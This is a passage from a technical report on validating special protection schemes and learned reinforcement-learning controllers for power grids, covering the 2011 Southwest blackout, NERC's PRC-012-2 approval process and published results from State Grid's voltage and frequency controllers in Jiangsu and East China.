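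The investigators also simulated the scheme operating by mistake when there were no outages or overloads. When demand in San Diego was above about 3,500 MW, this was likely to cause a voltage collapse and black out both San Diego and Baja California. In 2010 demand exceeded that level for 851 hours, or about 10% of the year, and during any of those hours a faulty measurement at one switchyard could have blacked out the region. The investigators recommended that Edison and the system operator consider taking the scheme out of service until they had verified that this risk was acceptable.

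### Models that missed the blackout

Engineers could have found much of this in simulation beforehand, but their models had important errors. IID's study for 8 September used a model of a peak summer day, when nearly every generator is running. Demand that day was still at summer levels, but owners had begun to take plants out for maintenance, and the affected area had over 1,000 MW less generation available than the model assumed. The study did not show that losing the Arizona line would overload the Coachella Valley transformers to their trip point.

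The investigators also found that two models of the western grid had different impedances for those same transformers. The impedance was 0.1 per unit (a standard relative scale) in WECC's planning model, but 0.05 in the model its control room used to simulate contingencies in real time. The resulting error in the transformers' calculated loading was about 16%, smaller than the factor of two in the impedance because a transformer is only one part of the path that the power takes.

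These transformers tripped because they were at 130% of their rating and their relays were set to trip at 127%. The 16% error was several times larger than that three-point margin. The investigators did not systematically compare the rest of the two models, so they doubted other values.

The investigators met a more serious problem when they tried to reproduce the whole event. Their simulation followed the measurements closely until the San Onofre scheme operated, but after that the standard models predicted neither the loss of the reactors nor the collapse of the island. SDG&E's own analysis indicated that automatic load shedding should have saved its system. The relays did disconnect up to 75% of SDG&E's load within 1.3 seconds, but the island collapsed anyway because generators in Baja California and San Diego were tripping at the same time. The investigators got a close match only after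 they added those trips from the records.

This is a problem for validating a controller by searching a simulator for the states where it does worst. The models were accurate until the grid entered a condition that nobody had studied. They then wrongly predicted that the grid would survive, so an adversarial search of these models would have missed the blackout.

### Overvoltage in Spain and Portugal

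The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a partial parallel. It was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, and ENTSO-E (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When voltage rose too far, protection relays disconnected generators that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more generators tripped. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists three major groups of trips, which removed about 2,000 MW in roughly 20 seconds.

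Some of these relays worked as designed, but the panel also found that many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short, is a closer match to the Californian schemes. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, reported that the grid's defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise voltage. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported in its account of the Spanish government's inquiry that load shedding may have added to the overvoltage in this way. ENTSO-E's panel concluded only that load shedding could not stop the blackout, so a contribution to the overvoltage is plausible but unconfirmed.

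### A trigger in place of a purpose

The S Line scheme resembles a policy that has misgeneralized its goal, because it acted on a proxy that stopped matching the intended objective when conditions changed. The scheme was meant to keep a transformer from overloading, but it was triggered by the flow on a line. While a single 230/161 kV transformer took everything the line delivered, a high flow meant that this transformer was at risk of overloading. Then IID changed the substation and began to rely on the scheme to protect another transformer, and a high flow no longer meant that the protected transformer was at risk. When the flow was low, the scheme did nothing, which was correct according to both its trigger and its purpose.

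An engineer could easily have devised a distinguishing test, by simulating a flow above 269 MW on the S Line with the 161/92 kV transformer lightly loaded and checking whether the scheme still tripped generators. An engineer who had the scheme's settings could have worked out the result from them without a simulator.

The main difference from a learned controller is that engineers chose the 269 MW trigger, knew what it stood for and wrote it down. They could repair the scheme by changing a number or switching off one of its two actions. A neural network has no such number to look up, so an operator would have to infer the trigger from many simulated runs. The S Line scheme also could not pursue an objective, because it had only two fixed actions and stopped once it had taken them. A learned controller with the same proxy might have looked for other generators to trip when tripping the first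 ones did not bring the flow down.

Being readable does not make fixed logic safe, though. Anyone with access to the S Line settings could have compared them with the transformer's rating, but there is no sign that anyone did after the grid changed. Reading the two schemes separately would not have been enough either, because the S Line logic contains nothing about Path 44 and the San Onofre logic nothing about generators in Mexico. An engineer would have had to simulate both schemes together, along with the turbine controls and load-shedding relays that would respond next, to see that one could push the current further above the other's trigger.

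Some of the investigators' methods don't depend on knowing why a scheme acts, so they would work just as well on a learned controller that nobody can interpret. The investigators removed one action at a time, compared the outcomes, and found that tripping the generators did the damage and opening the line helped. They also forced an action when there was no reason for it, which showed how much harm it could do by mistake. A learned controller has many more possible actions than a scheme that can only open five lines, but an operator could at least force the most drastic ones at times of high demand.

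On 1 October 2011, about three weeks after the blackout, WECC widened its definition of a remedial action scheme to include safety nets and local protection, the labels that had kept both schemes out of review. The approval standard for such schemes in North America is now PRC-012-2.

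## How special protection schemes are approved

PRC-012-2, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* standard, took effect on 1 January 2021, more than nine years after the Southwest blackout. It requires the owner of a scheme to get approval from another organisation before putting the scheme into service, and the checks continue for as long as the scheme remains in service.

Deciding who should review special protection schemes took years. An early version of the standard required regional bodies to review them but contained no procedure for doing so. FERC declined to approve that version in 2007, according to *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), the FERC order that approved PRC-012-2. Henneberg and Erwin, engineers at two western utilities, write in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC also saw a conflict of interest, because the same regional bodies audit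 compliance with the standards. By 2013 every region had its own review process, and several had their own definition of a special protection scheme. Henneberg and Erwin count 552 schemes in North America, just over half of them on the western grid.

PRC-012-2 is still the current version. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the regional body for Texas, lists the standards taking effect between October 2026 and 2029, and none of them replaces PRC-012-2. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) contains no project to revise it, though the plan lists AI tools as one of the main subjects of the next three years' work.

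### From the owner's file to approval

The owner first compiles a file for the Reliability Coordinator, which oversees grid security across a wide area, often covering several transmission operators. The file lists the contingencies and grid conditions that the scheme should handle, the actions it takes, and the studies showing that those actions work. For each study, the owner gives the date and the conditions and contingencies it covered. The file also contains the detection logic and settings, the owner's plan for testing the scheme, and an evaluation of how it interacts with other schemes and protection systems.

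Many schemes work in two stages, and the file must describe both. A scheme first arms, or becomes ready to act, when a certain contingency would endanger the grid. It then acts only if that contingency happens. In one of NERC's examples, a scheme arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. Below that, the grid can cope with the contingency, and tripping a generator would only do harm.

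The Reliability Coordinator has four full calendar months to review the file, unless it agrees on a different schedule with the owner. NERC gave it this job because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than other organisations to have a stake in the scheme. The review follows a checklist that covers, among other things, the scheme's timing, its arming conditions and its interactions with other schemes. The Coordinator can also ask about anything else that affects reliability. If it finds a problem, the owner must resolve it before the scheme goes into service, and the Coordinator makes the final decision.

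### Failed components and false trips

A scheme can fail to act when the grid needs it, or act when it shouldn't. PRC-012-2 has a separate test for each.

The first test is whether the grid still performs as well as the rules require for an event if one relay, communication channel or processor fails just when the scheme should act. NERC gives the example of a power station that becomes unstable after a short circuit unless a scheme trips one of its generating units. If the failure of a single relay could stop the scheme from tripping the unit, the design fails the test. The owner can fix this by adding a second relay, or by having the scheme arm more generation than it needs to trip, so that enough still trips if one command gets lost. Schemes built for extreme events don't need this protection, because the planning rules set no performance requirements for those events.

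The second test concerns inadvertent operation, where a malfunctioning component makes the scheme act when it isn't needed. The grid must remain stable, without cascading outages, and every line and voltage must stay within its limits. This applies even to schemes built for extreme events, such as the San Onofre scheme. But the test covers only what a single malfunction can set off, so an owner can also pass it by designing the scheme so that no single malfunction triggers it. *How SCE is Revolutionizing Grid Stability with Centralized Remedial Action Schemes (CRAS)*, by Zhang and Rodriguez, describes how Southern California Edison does this. Three processors each calculate whether to trip, and the substation relay acts only if at least two send the signal.

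"Limited impact" schemes, which can't cause or contribute to cascading, instability or voltage collapse by acting inadvertently or failing to act, are exempt from both tests. NERC's examples include a scheme that sheds load or trips generation to relieve one overloaded line. The owner would have to show that the grid can withstand losing that load or generation if the scheme acts when it shouldn't, and that if it fails to act, the overloaded line would do no damage outside a contained area.

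Some existing schemes entered the class without such a study because NERC accepted schemes that the western and north-eastern regions had already classed as local. The western definition considers only what happens if a scheme fails to operate, but the S Line scheme, also classed as local, caused damage by operating. NERC partly closes this gap by requiring a later evaluation to check for both kinds of error.

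### Checks after approval

The Planning Coordinator, which studies how the grid will perform in future years, carries out that evaluation. At least once every five full calendar years, it must check that each scheme still handles the conditions it was built for, avoids adverse interactions and passes the tests for malfunctions. According to Coyne, the first evaluations of existing schemes were due by 1 January 2026.

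The grid can change a lot in the five years between evaluations. The owner of the S Line scheme began relying on it to protect a different transformer without changing its logic. PRC-012-2 requires a new review when an owner changes what a scheme monitors or does, but it doesn't clearly require one when only the purpose changes. The Planning Coordinator may evaluate a scheme early if the grid has changed, but it doesn't have to.

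When a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, its owner has 120 days to analyse the event. The analysis must establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had any unintended or adverse effects. The S Line scheme responded as designed in 2011, so only the last two questions would have revealed a problem with it.

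If any of these checks finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a corrective action plan and must then carry it out. Henneberg and Erwin point out that the standard sets no deadline for finishing the work, because each plan contains its own timetable. In the meantime, operators may have to restrict flows on the grid.

Owners must also run a functional test of each scheme every six years, or every twelve if it has limited impact. Engineers feed the scheme known grid states and check that it takes the expected actions in time. They can test it in segments, and a correct response to a real event counts as a test of the parts that operated. These tests are good at finding a broken channel or a wrong setting, but they only work if someone already knows what the scheme should do in each state.

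### Testing the Jim Bridger scheme

The scheme at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming shows how much engineering it takes to make a scheme respond correctly. The station has four coal-fired units of 530 MW each and sends most of its power west over three 345 kV lines (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009, *PacifiCorp’s Jim Bridger RAS*). If one of those lines trips while the others are heavily loaded, the scheme must quickly disconnect generation to keep the grid stable. When the scheme is out of service, the station has to reduce its output to 1,300 MW, so the scheme allows up to 820 MW of extra generation.

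*Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) describes how the scheme calculates up to 64 "arming levels" every 200 milliseconds, one for each contingency it may have to handle. An arming level is in effect the most power that could flow west without the scheme having to trip generation if that contingency happened. The scheme calculates it with a polynomial that combines measured generation, flows on several paths and the condition of the lines. Engineers take the polynomial's coefficients from planning studies and store them in lookup tables, one for each season. The scheme then picks the set that matches the equipment currently out of service.

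In most cases, the amount of generation to shed is then

$$G = F - A - X,$$

where $F$ is the flow west, $A$ is the arming level for the contingency and $X$ is whatever the scheme has already shed in the last five seconds. Suppose that 2,200 MW is flowing west and the arming level for losing a certain line is 1,500 MW. If that line trips, the scheme must shed 700 MW. One unit isn't enough, so it trips a second one or some wind generation as well. It can never trip more than two of the four units in one scan, whatever the equation gives.

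The wind farms were the reason for the upgrade. A new 500 kV line brought their power to Jim Bridger, but the limit on flows to the west stayed at 2,400 MW. Because the wind farms are further away, tripping 1 MW there doesn't have the same effect as tripping 1 MW at the station, so planners had to calculate a conversion factor. They also simulated different tripping times and found that, in the worst cases, the grid stayed stable if the coal units tripped within five cycles of the fault, or about 83 milliseconds, and the wind farms within eight.

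The engineers then tested the logic on the actual controllers by connecting them to a simulator that supplied every signal they would receive in service, over both wires and communication links. Planners and operations staff wrote new test cases for the wind farms and converted the old cases to the new format so the team could check that the upgrade hadn't broken anything that used to work.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real control equipment to a simulated grid that responds to what the equipment does. The Jim Bridger tests used playback instead, in which the simulator feeds the controllers a prepared file. That works for a scheme that acts once on fixed rules. A real-time digital simulator calculates how the grid reacts as fast as a real grid would. *Validation of Out-of-Step Protection With a Real Time Digital Simulator* (Plumptre, Brettschneider and colleagues, 2006) describes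 using one with detailed models of generators to test relays for British Columbia's 500 kV grid, and reports that engineers had also used the technique to validate a generation-shedding scheme.

A learned controller that acts repeatedly needs the second kind of test. In the two-path example, the controller's first move changes the flows it must respond to next. A playback file would keep supplying flows as if the controller had not acted.

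Engineers still have to check the installed wiring, communication links and breakers on site, because both simulators only imitate them.

### The European rules

The European Union has no close equivalent of this approval process. Regulation 2017/2196 instead requires each transmission operator to draw up a system defence plan for emergencies across its whole grid. The plan must include automatic schemes against low frequency, high frequency and voltage collapse, as well as control-room procedures such as managing overloads and manually disconnecting customers. Operators must review the plan at least every five years. They must also review the relevant measures before a substantial change to the grid, which would have been useful for the S Line scheme.

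A companion regulation, 2017/1485, covers individual special protection schemes. A transmission operator that designs a scheme must evaluate what would happen if it functioned incorrectly, and coordinate its settings with the neighbouring operators it affects. The evaluation isn't restricted to malfunctioning components, so the rule is easier to apply to a learned controller than the North American wording, but it gives much less detail about what to check.

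### A neural network on the checklist

PRC-012-2 doesn't mention neural networks. The following is one reading of its text, not a ruling by NERC or FERC, and a Reliability Coordinator could reasonably interpret parts of the standard differently.

The standard may not apply to a learned controller. The official definition, which FERC quotes, covers schemes that "detect predetermined System conditions" and then take corrective action. A controller that accepts any grid state and always returns an action has no predetermined conditions in the usual sense. Its owner could argue that it falls outside the definition and needs no approval, which would be a perverse result.

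| Checklist item | With a neural network |
|---|---|
| The actions meet their objectives in the intended events and conditions | Engineers can simulate the listed events, but the network also acts in others |
| The timing is appropriate | Engineers can measure it as before |
| The arming conditions are clear and appropriate | The network has none unless engineers add them |
| The scheme avoids adverse interactions | Engineers must simulate the schemes together, since there is no written trigger to compare |
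| The owner knows the effects of incorrect operation | Engineers can force each action in simulation |
| The scheme does or doesn't have limited impact | The answer depends on the actions available, including sequences of them |
| One malfunctioning component can't push the grid past its limits | This covers faulty hardware but probably not a harmful choice |
| One failed component can't defeat the scheme | Spare hardware helps, but copies of a network share its mistakes |
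| The owner knows how future grid changes will affect the scheme | Nobody can tell from the weights which changes matter |
| The logic links actions to the right events and conditions | Reading the logic doesn't help |
| The design allows periodic testing | Engineers can test a network as often as they like |

The item on logic is the hardest to apply to a learned controller. A reviewer must verify that the logic "appropriately correlates desired actions (outputs) with events and conditions (inputs)". For a scheme that trips a generator when two lines are open, a reviewer can do this in a few minutes with a diagram. Reading the logic also covers states nobody simulated. For example, the reviewer can see that the scheme does nothing while both lines are in service, whatever else is happening on the grid.

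A reviewer can only check a neural network by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. A grid with 50 lines has 1,276 combinations with at most two lines out of service, and engineers could simulate all of them. But each combination can occur with any pattern of generation and demand. Ten possible levels at each of 20 locations already give $10^{20}$ patterns, so engineers can test only a sample.

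Learned controllers differ less from existing schemes than they seem to, though. The Jim Bridger equation is also a model that engineers fitted to study results, and nobody can tell whether a coefficient is right just by reading it. But the equation is much easier to review than a neural network because it has only a few terms. An engineer can see which measurements matter and work out how the result changes between the studied cases, where a network could behave quite differently.

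Zhang and Rodriguez suggest a less ambitious use of AI, helping to draft scheme logic and relay settings, which a reviewer could read like any other scheme. This avoids the problem but loses the ability to respond to outages that the written logic doesn't cover, which is a major reason for wanting a learned controller.

Engineers could partly address this problem by arming the controller only in conditions they have studied, using a simple rule that sits in front of the network and that a reviewer could read. In the two-path example, the rule might switch the controller off whenever a parallel circuit is out, unless the owner has tested it in that state. The operator would then need another way to handle the outage, such as the 1,300 MW limit that applies at Jim Bridger when the scheme there is unavailable.

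The duty to analyse every operation within 120 days needs rethinking too. A special protection scheme may go years without operating, as the San Onofre scheme did, but a controller that acts every five minutes could operate 105,120 times a year. Its owner would need software to analyse routine actions and select the ones that people should examine. Asking whether the controller "responded as designed" would achieve little, because engineers designed its training rather than its response. They could only confirm that the installed network gives the same output as the approved one for the same input.

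### A working component that chooses a harmful action

Suppose the controller in the two-path example pushes 550 MW onto a circuit rated at 300 MW while every sensor, processor and communication link is working. On the most natural reading, the limits for a malfunctioning component don't cover this case. NERC describes inadvertent operation as taking a programmed action without the conditions that should trigger it, but this controller responded to a real outage. It also didn't fail to operate.

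A harmful output from the network would not normally count as a malfunction, because a malfunction normally means that a component has departed from its design, and this network is doing what its weights determine. The standard treats a badly chosen setting in an ordinary scheme as a design problem for the reviewer to find. If the network were instead treated as a component and its harmful outputs as malfunctions, the owner would have to show that the grid stays within its limits whatever the network does, which would be a strong safeguard.

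The reviewer has the authority to look for harmful choices. The checklist requires the owner to identify the effects of incorrect operation, "including" inadvertent operation and failure to operate, which leaves room for other kinds. The Coordinator can also ask for any information that bears on reliability. But there is no fixed requirement for the owner to test harmful choices and keep the damage within a set limit.

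Voting doesn't supply one. If three processors run the same network on the same measurements, they will vote unanimously for 550 MW. Three separately trained networks might disagree, but they could also have learned the same proxy if none trained with a circuit out.

Restricting the available actions is more promising. Jim Bridger's limit of two units per scan holds even if the equation is badly wrong. Engineers could cap how far a learned controller may move a transformer or how much generation it may trip, and then simulate the worst it could do within those caps. If the worst case can't contribute to a cascade, the owner could seek limited impact status. The two-path controller would probably not qualify, because overloading the remaining parallel circuit could start a cascade. Owners also have an awkward incentive to seek this status, because it exempts a scheme from the malfunction tests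 and doubles the time between functional tests. A repeated-action controller would need a convincing worst-case study before anyone relaxed those checks.

### Whether retraining needs a new approval

An owner must repeat the review before making a "functional modification". This includes any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors, as well as changes to the conditions it monitors or the actions it takes. Retraining a neural network usually changes every weight, so it would very likely count as a change of logic.

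Retraining a learned controller does not fit NERC's exemption for some changes of settings, even if an owner regards the controller's weights as settings. The exempt changes, such as lowering an arming level from 500 to 450 MW or raising a load-shedding trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amps, each move one number, and an engineer can work out which events will now have a different outcome. Retraining a controller to improve its response to one outage may change its response to others. Retraining does not fit the exemption for correcting errors either, because a reviewer cannot confine the review to the part of a neural network that changed, as they could by comparing the old and new versions of a line of written logic.

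A tool from PNNL, a US national laboratory, falls somewhere in between. It recalculates the coefficients of a special protection scheme to suit near real-time grid conditions, and the laboratory tested it on the Jim Bridger scheme. The equation can keep the same form while its coefficients change, so a reviewer could approve the equation, the method for calculating the coefficients and a permitted range for each one. A reviewer would learn very little from a range for each weight in a neural network, because the weights' effects depend on one another.

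If retraining does count, an owner who retrained every month would have the next version ready long before the Coordinator had to finish reviewing the last one. It is more practical to freeze the approved network and retrain only when there is a good reason. The owner and the Coordinator could agree in advance on a set of tests for every new version and a faster schedule for reviewing the results, which the standard permits. The old tests should stay in that set, as they did at Jim Bridger, in case retraining leaves an old proxy in place. A controller that kept learning in service would be a new scheme after every update, so no Coordinator could approve it under this process.

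## The voltage controller in Jiangsu's control centre

In November 2019, engineers installed a learned voltage controller in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast. They updated its training twice a week, which would have been impractical under North America's four-month reviews. The controller grew out of Grid Mind, a project at State Grid's research institute in California.

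Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 means 5% above nominal. Each power station has a voltage setpoint, and its generators supply or absorb reactive power to hold it. A controller that chooses the setpoints of several stations together can bring voltages elsewhere on the grid back within limits.

### A perfect score from two actions

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested Grid Mind on a standard model with 14 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. The controller chose one of five setpoints for each of five generators, which gave it 3,125 possible actions. It earned a reward if every voltage was then between 0.95 and 1.05, and a penalty otherwise. An episode's score was the average over its attempts, so fixing the voltages in one action scored best. The controller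 learned to fix most cases in one or two actions, even when one of four lines was out of service. The final test used 10,000 new cases, but outages of the same four lines.

Diao and colleagues suggested that engineers can trust a controller more, and use it online, once it performs well on many unseen episodes. Thayer and Overbye reproduced the experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), and their results give a good reason to be careful. With all lines in service, their controller fixed all 5,000 test cases using only two of its 3,125 actions. The model starts with three generators set above 1.05, and the load never rose enough to pull any voltage below 0.95. Every episode therefore began with the same kind of problem, which two fixed sets of setpoints were enough to solve. A controller that had learned only to apply those two settings would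 get the same perfect score as one that had learned to bring voltages within limits.

With one line out, the reproduced controller fixed 83.8% of cases. When its first action failed, it sometimes repeated that action or cycled through the same sequence until the episode ended, which looks like incompetence. Thayer and Overbye then built a harder version with random initial setpoints and much more varied loads. Their best networks fixed 36.2% of the cases that began outside the limits. A simple rule, which adjusts the generator electrically nearest to the worst voltage, fixed 40.8%, and Thayer and Overbye suspected that few of the remaining cases had any solution. The rule is also easier for a reviewer to understand than the networks.

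### Six weeks of results

The Jiangsu prototype used a newer training method and measurements from a real grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the prototype, which exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the control room's main software. It calculated setpoints for 12 generators at five power stations around the city of Zhangjiagang, whose grid has 45 substations and about 100 lines. It was meant to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07, keep lines within their ratings, and reduce transmission losses by at least 0.5%.

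The published results cover the six weeks from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020. The team collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid, and the controller produced valid settings for 99.41% of them. It fixed the voltage violations in 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots that had them and improved the other five. Losses fell by 3.6% on average.

It is less clear whether anyone carried out those settings. Parts of the paper read as if the controller adjusted the generators itself. But Diao and colleagues attribute their results to numerical simulations in a real-time environment, and they end by announcing a pilot project, then under way, to apply learned voltage control "in a closed-loop form" by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. They probably would not have called this a further step if the prototype had already been acting on its own. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), a set of slides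 from five months before the installation, shows a supervisor verifying each action before the grid receives it. Shi and Wang planned for Grid Mind to assist operators first and only later become the core of an operating "robot".

So the prototype most likely only gave advice, and software calculated what that advice would have achieved. If so, the 3.6% saving was simulated, and the six weeks were close to shadow operation, in which a controller runs on live data but nobody carries out its outputs.

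The offline test scores have a separate problem. Diao and colleagues made two extra copies of the data, shuffled them and set aside 20% for testing. If they shuffled all three copies together, about 96% of the test items also appeared in the training set.

### What 1,000 winter snapshots showed

Several members of the team then studied a larger part of the Jiangsu grid. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, used 10,433 snapshots from January to March 2020 and treated each as a state with a violation to fix. Their network took in 1,442 measurements and chose setpoints for 16 power stations. An episode ended in success as soon as no voltage or line was outside its limits. The reward after each step was

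$$R=\begin{cases}R_+ & \text{if there are no violations,}\\[4pt] -0.1\sum_i \max(S_i-S_i^{\max},0)^2-1000\sum_j \max\big((V_j-V_j^{\min})(V_j-V_j^{\max}),0\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $S_i$ is the flow on line $i$, $V_j$ is the voltage at bus $j$ and $R_+$ is a fixed bonus for success. The product in the second sum is positive only when a voltage lies outside its limits. With the prototype's limits of 0.97 and 1.07, a voltage of 1.08 costs $1000 \times 0.11 \times 0.01 = 1.1$ points. A line overloaded by one unit, usually 100 MVA, costs 0.1. The penalty for a substantial overload is therefore less than a tenth of the penalty for a slight overvoltage.

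Zhou and colleagues picked 9,433 snapshots at random for training and kept 1,000 for testing. They compared four ways of choosing setpoints.

| Method | Unsolved in training set (of 9,433) | Unsolved in test set (of 1,000) | Average steps per case in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, up to 1,000 steps | 127 | 13 | 11.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, actions partly random | 138 | 16 | 2.91 |
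| Reinforcement learning, deterministic | 226 | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 196 | 21 | 1 |

The deterministic controller, which always takes the same action in the same state, fixed 978 test cases in one step each and never fixed the other 22. Since random actions failed in only 13 cases, at least nine of those 22 had a solution that used the same power stations.

Comparing the controller with hundreds of random setpoints is easy and useful in a simulator, though nobody would try it on a live grid. The comparison separates cases that the controller should have solved from cases that may have no solution, a distinction an adversary needs to estimate regret. The nine or more missed solutions probably reflect a lack of skill rather than a wrong objective. The controller failed slightly more often on the training set than on the test set, so unfamiliar states don't seem to have been the problem.

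### What a random split can and cannot show

Zhou and colleagues split the data at random to remove the effect of the season. This is a reasonable way to check whether a network has memorised individual snapshots, but it makes the test states very similar to the training states. With 1,000 of 10,433 snapshots in the test set, about 99% of the test snapshots would have the snapshot just before or just after them in the training set. If the snapshots came from five-minute data, as in the prototype, the grid had often barely changed between one snapshot and the next.

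The test score therefore measures how well the controller interpolates between grid states like those in its training data. Both the training and test sets almost certainly include any week-long maintenance outage, but neither includes the loss of a line that stayed in service all winter. The score doesn't measure how the controller would handle August, a new substation or a reversal of the usual flows. Like other held-out tests drawn from the training conditions, it can't be used to detect a proxy objective that works all winter but fails under other conditions.

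Jiangsu's grid has also changed since then. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu builds China’s most comprehensive energy-storage management system* (2025) reports a record peak load of 156 million kW, over 100 million kW of connected renewables, and large swings in solar output during the day and in the evening.

Splitting the data by time makes the test more demanding and requires nothing extra. Zhou and colleagues could have trained on January and February and tested on March. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a better split in *Real-time scheduling of renewable power systems through planning-based reinforcement learning*, for a simulated controller that schedules power stations in a Chinese province. They took their training and test data from two consecutive years, so they tested the controller on a year outside its training data.

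Engineers can also test a controller on outages left out of its training. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, tested a voltage controller on the grid model that New England's operator uses. The controller had trained with 20 selected outages of one or two elements. In 5,000 simulated cases with ten other outages, it brought the voltages within limits in a single step every time. This is much stronger evidence than the Jiangsu test that such controllers can cope with new outages. However, ten outages are few for a grid of that size, and success required only that the voltages end within limits.

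Shi and colleagues also trained controllers on deliberately inaccurate models of a 200-bus grid and tested them on the accurate model. Errors of up to 20% in line impedances did little harm to voltage control. Models used in practice can have larger errors, however. Before the 2011 Southwest blackout, two models of the same transformers differed by a factor of two.

### The success bonus and the learned objective

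Zhou and colleagues varied the bonus $R_+$ to find out which parts of the reward mattered. Training failed with a bonus of 0, took 3,400 steps with a bonus of 1, and took 900 steps with a bonus of 80 or more. They then replaced the penalty formula with a flat −1 for every unsuccessful step. Training failed with bonuses of −1, 0 and 1, but again took only 900 steps with a bonus of 1,000. The weighted penalty therefore helped when the bonus was 1 but made no visible difference when the bonus was large. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the controller learned mostly from the last, successful step of each episode.

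In any case that has a one-step solution, all these rewards favour fixing the violation at once. The bonus changed how readily the controller learned to do this, but the engineers' stated aim stayed the same.

The rewards differ in cases that the controller can't fix, because only the penalty applies there. Under the flat version, a line 1% over its limit and a line 50% over receive the same penalty, so training doesn't steer the controller toward the smaller overload. Zhou and colleagues evaluated a controller trained with a bonus of 1,000, but they don't specify which penalty it had or report how large the violations were in the 22 unsolved cases. Without those sizes, an operator can't tell whether the controller limited the damage or made it worse.

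The reward also defines success loosely. A voltage just inside its limit earns the same bonus as one with plenty of room, and no part of the reward depends on whether the grid could survive the next contingency. A reward of this kind can allow unnecessary switching that success rates alone would not reveal. When Shi and colleagues rewarded a controller only for acceptable voltages, it adjusted 16 or 17 transformers in 9,828 of 10,000 test cases. When they added a bonus for each device left alone, it most often adjusted ten.

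The Jiangsu controller's inputs were voltages, flows and generator outputs, with no line ratings or voltage limits. It therefore could not have learned the intended objective in the two-path example, which was to keep every path within its rating at the time. If an operator lowered a line's rating on a hot day and nothing else changed, the controller would receive the same measurements and choose the same setpoints. An engineer could discover this limitation by reading the list of inputs, without running any tests.

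### Learning from successful examples

If only successful steps matter, an engineer could train a network on those alone, and Zhou and colleagues tried this. They ran random actions on the training cases and saved about 20,000 pairs of a state and an action that fixed it. They then trained a network to predict the action from the state. This is imitation learning, in which a network copies examples instead of maximising a reward. Many of the saved states came after several random actions in an episode, so they were more varied than the original snapshots.

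After three passes through the data, the network left 21 test cases unsolved, one fewer than the deterministic controller from reinforcement learning, which needed much more training. The network's test score isn't fully independent of its training, though, because the published procedure stops training once the network does well enough on a sample of the test set.

Imitation learning is useful for validation because reviewers can inspect the examples. The simulator has already confirmed that each saved action works in the grid state it was saved with. A reviewer could also remove every action that leaves a voltage too near its limit or the grid unable to survive another outage, and then retrain the controller. That is easier than predicting how a new penalty term will affect a policy.

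However, a network can copy good examples without learning what makes them good. If nearly all the winter examples call for similar setpoints, the network can learn to produce those setpoints regardless of the voltages, much as Thayer and Overbye's controller did with its two actions. Where several actions work in the same state, a network that copies all of them may produce a compromise between them that doesn't work.

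### Five controllers in East China

*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different task, frequency control, for State Grid's East China branch. The region imports power over long direct-current links, and if one fails, frequency drops until generators replace the missing power. Five provincial areas normally share this work in fixed proportions, which often overloads the lines between them. A learned controller would choose each power station's output to restore frequency without overloading those lines.

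The team started from operating data for May to August 2021, varied the loads by up to 10% and simulated failures of two direct-current links. They trained five controllers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, and tested each on 20,000 cases.

| Controller | Frequency problems left | Cases with overloaded lines | Average cut in losses |
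|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.03% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.07% |
| 3 | 0 | 68 | 1.83% |
| 4 | 0 | 86 | 2.56% |
| 5 | 0 | 16 | 2.80% |

Even the fourth controller did far better than sharing the work in proportion to the generators' reserves, which overloaded at least one line in every case. The first two left no overloads and also reduced losses the most, so they did not gain security at the expense of efficiency. The engineers had produced them in the same way as the others.

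Zhou and colleagues' training method limits the expected number of overloads, which is an average over many states, so a controller can satisfy the limit and still overload lines in particular cases. This explains why their results contradict their conclusion that the method is guaranteed to meet operating constraints.

The reward is also odd because, as printed, it counts the power imbalance only while a line is overloaded. With no overloads, the reward is a constant minus either production costs or losses. If it uses production costs, a controller could score well by leaving generation short, because producing less is cheaper. None of the five learned to do so. Perhaps the printed formula omits a term, or the simulator forces generation and demand to balance. A reviewer would have to find out which, because they couldn't tell from the perfect record on frequency that the reward might be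 wrong.

Zhou and colleagues sensibly advise training several controllers, keeping the best and comparing or checking their decisions before carrying them out. But the test can't distinguish between the first two controllers. Even if a controller had no failures in 20,000 independent cases, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.015%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to cases like those in the test, which don't include the failure of a third direct-current link. Engineers could simulate that failure and look for states where the two controllers choose very different actions. Those states would make good tests for telling the controllers apart, and engineers could find them without first guessing which proxy objective a controller might be pursuing.

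### After the pilot

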